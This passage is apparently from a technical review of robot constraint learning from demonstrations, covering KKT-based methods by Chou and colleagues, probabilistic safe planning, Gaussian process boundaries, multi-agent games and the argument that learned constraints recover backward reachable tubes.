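Chou and colleagues prove that the loop returns the shortest formula under which every demonstration is optimal, if the language provided can express one. The proof requires each demonstration to be locally optimal once its sequence of visits is fixed. It also requires a complete planner, meaning one that always finds a better trajectory than the demonstration when there is one. In the experiments with nonlinear dynamics, the planner first solved a simplified version of the motion and then adjusted the result with a numerical optimizer, which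 can fail. If the planner misses a better trajectory, the loop may accept a formula that leaves out one of the demonstrator's rules.

If δ is too small, a permissible trajectory can count as a counterexample and eliminate the true formula. If δ is too large, trajectories that break a rule and lower the cost only modestly no longer count, and the loop may return a formula without that rule. To estimate δ, Chou and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator repeat a task and estimating the lowest possible cost from the spread of the results. With 25 repetitions in a simulated example, they estimated δ as 0.008, slightly above the true value of 0.007. This method treats the repetitions as independent samples, so its estimate of δ would probably be too low for a person who makes the same unnecessary detour every time.

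For comparison, they ran TeLEx, a program by Jha and colleagues that also learns from successful examples only. It looks for a formula that the data satisfy as tightly as possible and ignores what the demonstrator was trying to minimize. In a small test, a robot had to visit a box that was off the straight line to its goal. Both programs received the formula's structure and had to find the box. The KKT method recovered it exactly, while repeated runs of TeLEx returned different boxes, all of which fit the data tightly. The result supports using the demonstrator's objective when the observer knows it, but provides little evidence about tasks where the observer has to guess it.

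### What one demonstration leaves open

In one simulated task, a robot had to fetch a mug, go to a coffee machine and then go to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. The locations were known, and the algorithm had to find the formula. From a single demonstration, it learned that the mug came before the coffee. It missed the rule that the coffee came before the goal, because the best path on that floor plan was the same with or without that rule.

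Chou and colleagues then added a demonstration from a second floor plan, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. The algorithm first proposed a formula that required visiting the three places in any order. It rejected this formula after finding a more efficient path than the demonstration that also visited all three, and returned the true formula on the next attempt. The first result had met every requirement of the theorem but would still have let a robot finish without coffee in the mug. A formula that makes the demonstrations optimal can omit a rule if following that rule didn't make the demonstrated paths less efficient.

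In the drink-serving task, a simulated arm with seven joints had to press a button on a faucet, grasp the cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup upright after grasping it. The learner had approximate locations for the regions and two human demonstrations from different starting positions. With δ at 0.7, a trajectory counted as a counterexample only if its cost was less than about 59 percent of a demonstration's.

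The algorithm took three iterations of 30 minutes each. Its first formula let the arm visit the button and the cup in either order and required the upright pose only once the hand had reached the customer. The second corrected the pose but not the order, and the third was the true formula. The algorithm could detect the missing order rule from only one of the two demonstrations, because going to the cup first would have lowered the cost only from that starting position. Both demonstrations also passed through a region irrelevant to the task, but the algorithm left it out of the formula because passing through it had not raised the cost.

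In the quadrotor task, the aircraft had to visit three regions in any order and avoid a building. Spec-optimality alone is enough when the visits can be in any order, so the program could find the regions, the formula and the cost weights together, without the loop. With four demonstrations, this took 44 minutes, and the regions, formula and weights were all exactly right.

With only one demonstration, the program swapped the labels of the building and one of the regions to visit. The recordings did not include labels for the regions. The program could identify the building only by the fact that it stood on the ground, and one flight was not enough to determine which of the four boxes did. Adding a second demonstration corrected the error, and Chou and colleagues note that labeling the regions would also prevent it.

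### A delivery task on a physical arm

For the physical test, a Kuka arm had to put a can of soup in an open box, deliver the box while keeping it upright, and then deliver a packet of crackers somewhere else. Chou and colleagues recorded one demonstration in virtual reality. They supplied the cost function and 15 propositions, such as "the soup is grasped", so only the formula was unknown. Nine of the propositions concerned objects irrelevant to the task.

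The original program was too slow with so many propositions, so they used a variant that fixes in advance how many times each operator can be used. The algorithm rejected 13 formulas and found the true one on the 14th iteration, after five minutes in total. One rejected formula would have allowed the arm to deliver the soup without its box, and another enforced the upright pose at the wrong moments.

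The choice of operators helped the search considerably. Chou and colleagues had defined some of them for this kind of task, including one that requires an event to occur eventually and a condition to hold whenever it does. The true formula uses that operator four times, "and" four times, and an ordering operator once. The program had exactly those nine operators to work with, plus one "eventually". Someone who did not already know the formula would have to allow for more operators, and the search would probably take longer.

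The arm then carried out the task in a real room with different furniture and the objects in new places. The formula refers to objects and delivery areas rather than coordinates, so it needed no change. A depth camera located the objects, but its estimates wrongly had a mustard bottle upside down and a pitcher turned by about 90 degrees. Neither was part of the task, and the arm made both deliveries in the right order.

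## Late 2020 to 2026: Acting when the constraint remains uncertain

A planner that uses only guaranteed-safe states needs an unbroken path through them from start to goal, and a few demonstrations rarely provide one. In a home full of obstacles, most of the room stays undecided, so the guaranteed-safe region may be tiny or split into separate pieces. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) therefore lets the robot cross undecided space while keeping the probability of violating a constraint low.

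### A belief over the consistent constraints

To calculate that probability, the planner needs the whole set of consistent constraints. Four numbers describe a single box-shaped obstacle in the plane, so every possible obstacle is a point in a four-dimensional parameter space. Chou and colleagues prove that when the unsafe set is a union of boxes, the consistent parameter values also form a union of boxes. Their algorithm finds the largest box of parameter values that all satisfy the KKT conditions, removes it, and looks for the largest box in what remains. After a finite number of rounds nothing is left, and the boxes together contain every consistent constraint.

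Each box contains infinitely many parameter values, but the program doesn't have to check them one by one. A linear condition a·θ ≤ b holds everywhere in a box with center θ and half-widths s₁, s₂, … if it holds at the worst corner:

> a·θ + |a₁|s₁ + |a₂|s₂ + … ≤ b

The researchers then turn the set into a belief over constraints. The user supplies a prior, a probability distribution over θ before any demonstration. The researchers assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint for which it is locally optimal. Bayes' rule then gives each inconsistent constraint a probability of zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. With a uniform prior, the probability that a path is safe is the fraction, by volume, of the consistent parameter values under which it is safe.

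This probability depends on the prior and the parameterization. Suppose the demonstrations determine the sides of a box that stands on the ground, but its top could be anywhere from 2 to 6 meters up. With a uniform prior, a flight at 5 meters clears the box with a probability of 75 percent. Chou and colleagues also try a prior that favors larger boxes in proportion to their size, which in this example would lower the probability to about 66 percent with the same demonstrations.

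### Planning to a safety threshold

The planner searches for the optimal path that obeys the known constraints and is safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. Calculating this probability exactly would require integrating over a complicated region of parameter space. Instead, the planner chooses a few boxes of parameter values, requires the path to be safe under every constraint in them, and adds up their volumes. The boxes may leave out other parameter values for which the path is also safe, so the path is at least as safe as calculated, but a better path may exist.

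The planner can also search for the safest path, or the one with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety. For problems too nonlinear for this approach, it plans with a finite sample of constraints drawn from the belief, which loses the guarantee.

While the robot moves, its sensors detect which states are safe or unsafe. The algorithm discards the constraints that conflict with these readings, updates the belief and plans again. If no unexpected obstacles appear, the robot needs to change plans only at undecided states, so it can compute the alternatives in advance.

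In one test, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain extent. The load limited how hard the aircraft could safely work its rotors. From a single demonstration, the algorithm learned that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe, but it could not determine whether values between 97.85 and 100 were. No path could reach the goal in time and satisfy every constraint consistent with the demonstration. The first plan flew over all the possible obstacles but risked exceeding the effort limit, and the algorithm's belief about the constraints gave it a 69 percent probability of being safe.

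With replanning, the quadrotor broke a constraint 0.54 times per run on average. A planner that sampled possible constraints and obeyed as many as it could averaged 1.30 violations. An optimistic planner, which avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe region and a small margin around it, averaged 9.10. Over 500,000 simulated runs, the numbers of violations closely matched the predicted frequencies. But the simulated constraints came from the same uniform belief that the planner used, so the match confirms the calculation but is not evidence that the prior suits real obstacles.

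The arm test shows what happens when the parameterization is wrong. A simulated seven-joint arm had to move from below a shelf to above it, after two demonstrations that partly revealed the shelf's extent. The model contained one box. The arm planned a route around everything that box might cover but hit a second box on the lower shelf. Until then, the belief had assigned zero probability to a second obstacle.

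The contact sensor detected only that some point on the end of the arm had touched something. No single box fit this contact, the demonstrations and the space the arm had already crossed safely, so the algorithm added a second box, which raised the number of parameters from six to twelve. The arm then swung wider and reached the goal. Its joints turned through a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 for a planner without the demonstrations or the box model, and 143.31 for an optimistic planner that assumed every route was free until it hit something. The algorithm detected its mistake only through the collision, which is acceptable for a light bump against a shelf but not for contact with a person.

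The third test had 30 unknown parameters. Five demonstrations revealed five obstacles in a maze but gave little information about their size, and the quadrotor's laser scanner had a range of two meters. Chou and colleagues' method used an average control effort of 1.28. Using only guaranteed-safe states took 6.29, because the aircraft had to go around every possible obstacle. An optimistic planner explored a likely dead end and averaged 5.51. In this test, Chou and colleagues also ruled out collisions during the flight by requiring that, wherever the plan entered undecided space, the aircraft could detect danger in time to brake without entering any possible obstacle.

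Updating the belief can be slow. Updating it after a single contact took 30 minutes, because any of 300 points on the arm might have been the one that touched. The update from a laser scan of 30,000 points took only 1.4 seconds, because each point is known to be either safe or unsafe.

### Learning a boundary without choosing its shape

Box models are unwieldy for objects such as trees. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) dropped the fixed parameterization in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. They used the KKT conditions to extract two kinds of information that don't depend on an assumed form for the obstacle.

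The first is where the demonstrator touched the boundary, which the algorithm finds using the stationarity condition, as in the January 2020 method. The second is the direction of the constraint's gradient there, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The algorithm keeps a direction only if the KKT conditions allow no other.

It then fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to these points and directions. For every location, the Gaussian process gives a best estimate and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. Chou and colleagues compared this approach with the January 2020 KKT method, which had to represent each obstacle as a union of boxes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of states wrongly marked safe, followed by the percentage wrongly marked unsafe.

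| Unknown constraint | Gaussian process, best estimate | Gaussian process with a margin of two standard deviations | Union of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation limit for a car | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 |
| Two boxes, quadrotor | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Tree, quadrotor | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 |
| Obstacle for a three-link arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 |

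The box method was perfect when the obstacles were two boxes and this was specified in advance. On the other shapes, it timed out after one to six hours with much of the unsafe set still missing. Most of the Gaussian process's errors were inside obstacles or far from any demonstration. A safety margin removed nearly all the dangerous errors but also marked much of the free space as unsafe, which again left too little room to plan.

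The planner computes the probability that a whole path is safe, and the researchers set the threshold at 90 percent. The plans they show were all safe under the true constraint. The computed probability again depends on a prior, because the calculation assumes that the true constraint is a random draw from the Gaussian process. That process favors smooth functions and fits the corners of a box poorly. The method also assumes that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal, which may not hold if the demonstrator can't see the whole scene. Chou, Ozay and Berenson studied demonstrators with limited visibility in a separate 2021 paper with a fourth researcher, Knuth.

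Other groups have also used the KKT conditions. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show when an observer can recover linear constraints exactly by solving linear equations. The observer needs enough independent states at which each constraint is active. When the observer doesn't know how many constraints there are or when they are active, Papadimitriou and Li look for constraints that violate the KKT conditions as little as possible.

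### Asking for the right demonstration

The Michigan papers calculated the uncertainty about the constraint but took the demonstrations as given. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses that uncertainty to choose which demonstration would help most. Its algorithm draws several possible constraints from the Gaussian process and finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. It then picks a start and a goal such that the shortest route between them would probably touch the boundary at that point, and requests a demonstration.

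The best start and goal depend on whether the obstacle bulges outward or curves inward there. This is unknown, so the algorithm requests one pair suited to each case.

For a simulated wheeled robot and three obstacles, this method classified between 99.6 and 100 percent of test points correctly, compared with 94.9 to 99.1 percent for randomly chosen starts and goals. For a quadrotor near an hourglass-shaped obstacle, it classified 99.2 percent correctly, compared with 94.2 percent for random choices. Most of the improvement was near the boundaries, where a planner looking for short routes tends to go. Qiu and colleagues also found fewer errors with a physical seven-joint arm, but gave no percentages because its constraint space was too large to sample well.

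Requesting demonstrations near an unknown boundary carries some risk. The algorithm required only a 0.55 probability, or 0.3 in one case, that each start and goal was safe. A human demonstrator would know the real constraint and could refuse an unsafe request, but the algorithm would then have to generate a different one.

A robot can also resolve the uncertainty itself. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with mechanical constraints, such as whether a part slides or turns on a hinge. One recorded motion may fit both, since a short pull on a cabinet door looks much like a short pull on a drawer. People who know a task well also tend to avoid the contacts that would show which constraint applies. The robot therefore computes which exploratory movements would best distinguish the candidates and tries them. Testing this way is reasonable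 for a drawer, where a wrong guess does little harm, but not for a rule the robot must never break.

### Rules that govern several robots

Some constraints apply between moving agents, such as how much distance two vehicles keep from each other. In *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) extend the KKT method to these constraints. They assume that the demonstrated paths form a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could lower its own cost by slightly changing its path while the others kept to theirs. Each agent's path therefore satisfies its own KKT conditions, and the algorithm searches for constraint parameters that satisfy all of these conditions together.

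The guarantee from the single-robot case still holds, provided that the paths are in equilibrium and the parameterization is correct. The researchers also prove that no demonstration can reveal a rule's parameters if the other constraints already keep the agents strictly within that rule. For example, demonstrations by two robots in a ten-meter room can't show whether the robots must also stay within 50 meters of each other.

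Treating the other agents as moving obstacles does not work as well. In a simulation with three quadrotors, the January 2020 method did this and failed to recover one aircraft's constraint. It also wrongly classified the demonstrations as suboptimal because it did not account for the other aircraft also making way. The new method recovered all the parameters exactly. It is still fast with many agents if the constraint is simple. When the constraint was a minimum distance between agents, solving took 0.03 seconds with two agents and 6.24 seconds with 100.

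Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with one that represents collision avoidance as a penalty in each agent's cost. Across 100 pairs of starts and goals, the penalty method's plans violated the minimum distance 36 percent of the time, while plans from the learned constraint never did. This supports the original case for hard constraints, but the penalty was a weak baseline. It becomes infinite only when two agents occupy the same point, and it has an adjustable weight but no parameter for the minimum distance.

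In tests with two physical ground robots, the demonstrations weren't exactly in equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover such demonstrations, and the algorithm recovered a box-shaped constraint less accurately from them. The researchers planned using only trajectories that the algorithm had classified as safe, and the robots stayed clear of each other.

### Forbidden states and hopeless ones

In 2023, Kim and colleagues developed a constraint learning method for reinforcement learning that uses demonstrations of several tasks sharing one constraint. The method is a game in which one player finds the best policy for each task under the current constraint, and the other changes the constraint to penalize those policies as much as possible compared with the experts' behavior. In a 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues observe that many other algorithms in the field can be seen as solving the same game.

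Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that this approach doesn't recover the constraint the expert had in mind. A car speeding toward a tree one meter away can no longer avoid hitting it. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states like this, where failure is unavoidable, together with the failures themselves. An expert who avoids trees will never enter the tube, because doing so would lead to a crash. The optimal behavior is therefore the same whether the expert is avoiding the tree or the tube, and safe demonstrations can't show which.

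The researchers then prove that an idealized version of the game returns exactly the tube. A learner with no constraint visits every state, while the expert visits every state except those in the tube, so a classifier trained to tell them apart marks the tube as unsafe. The proof assumes that the expert acts randomly enough to reach every safe state. Ordinary demonstrations miss some safe states, which the classifier may also mark as unsafe. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in their experiments to these gaps.

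They tested Kim and colleagues' algorithm on two simulated cars, with about 200 demonstrations for each. The more agile car could steer away from a round obstacle almost at once, so its tube was hardly larger than the obstacle, while the other car's tube was noticeably larger. In both cases the learned constraint resembled the tube. A constraint learned from a less agile vehicle would therefore make a more agile one too cautious, keeping it out of places from which it could easily escape.

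The argument that the two explanations produce the same behavior also applies to the Michigan methods. If the parameterization can express both the obstacle and its tube, and no demonstration ends inside the tube, both are consistent with optimal demonstrations. The Michigan methods leave the states around the obstacle undecided, because the obstacle alone is a consistent constraint and does not forbid them. Kim and colleagues' algorithm would mark those states unsafe.

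In most of the Michigan experiments on obstacles, the parameterization couldn't express the tube because the constraint space contained only positions. Whether a car beside a tree can still avoid hitting it also depends on the car's speed and heading. An exception would be a dead end too narrow to turn around in, for a vehicle that can't reverse. Failure is unavoidable from every position in it, so no demonstration could show whether the dead end itself was forbidden. As a similar remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics.

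Knowing the dynamics also helps explain a demonstrator's detours. In the Gaussian process experiment with a car, one path curved only because the car could not turn sharply, and the algorithm correctly inferred that the path never touched the boundary. In the quadrotor maze, the algorithm learned where the obstacles might be, and the planner separately computed where the aircraft could still brake. A more agile aircraft could use the same learned obstacles with its own braking distance.

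This separation works only if the observer models the demonstrator's dynamics correctly. If the demonstrator's car can't turn as sharply as the observer believes, some shortcuts it seems to have avoided were impossible for it, and the observer will mark free ground as forbidden. The learned constraint would then depend on the vehicle.
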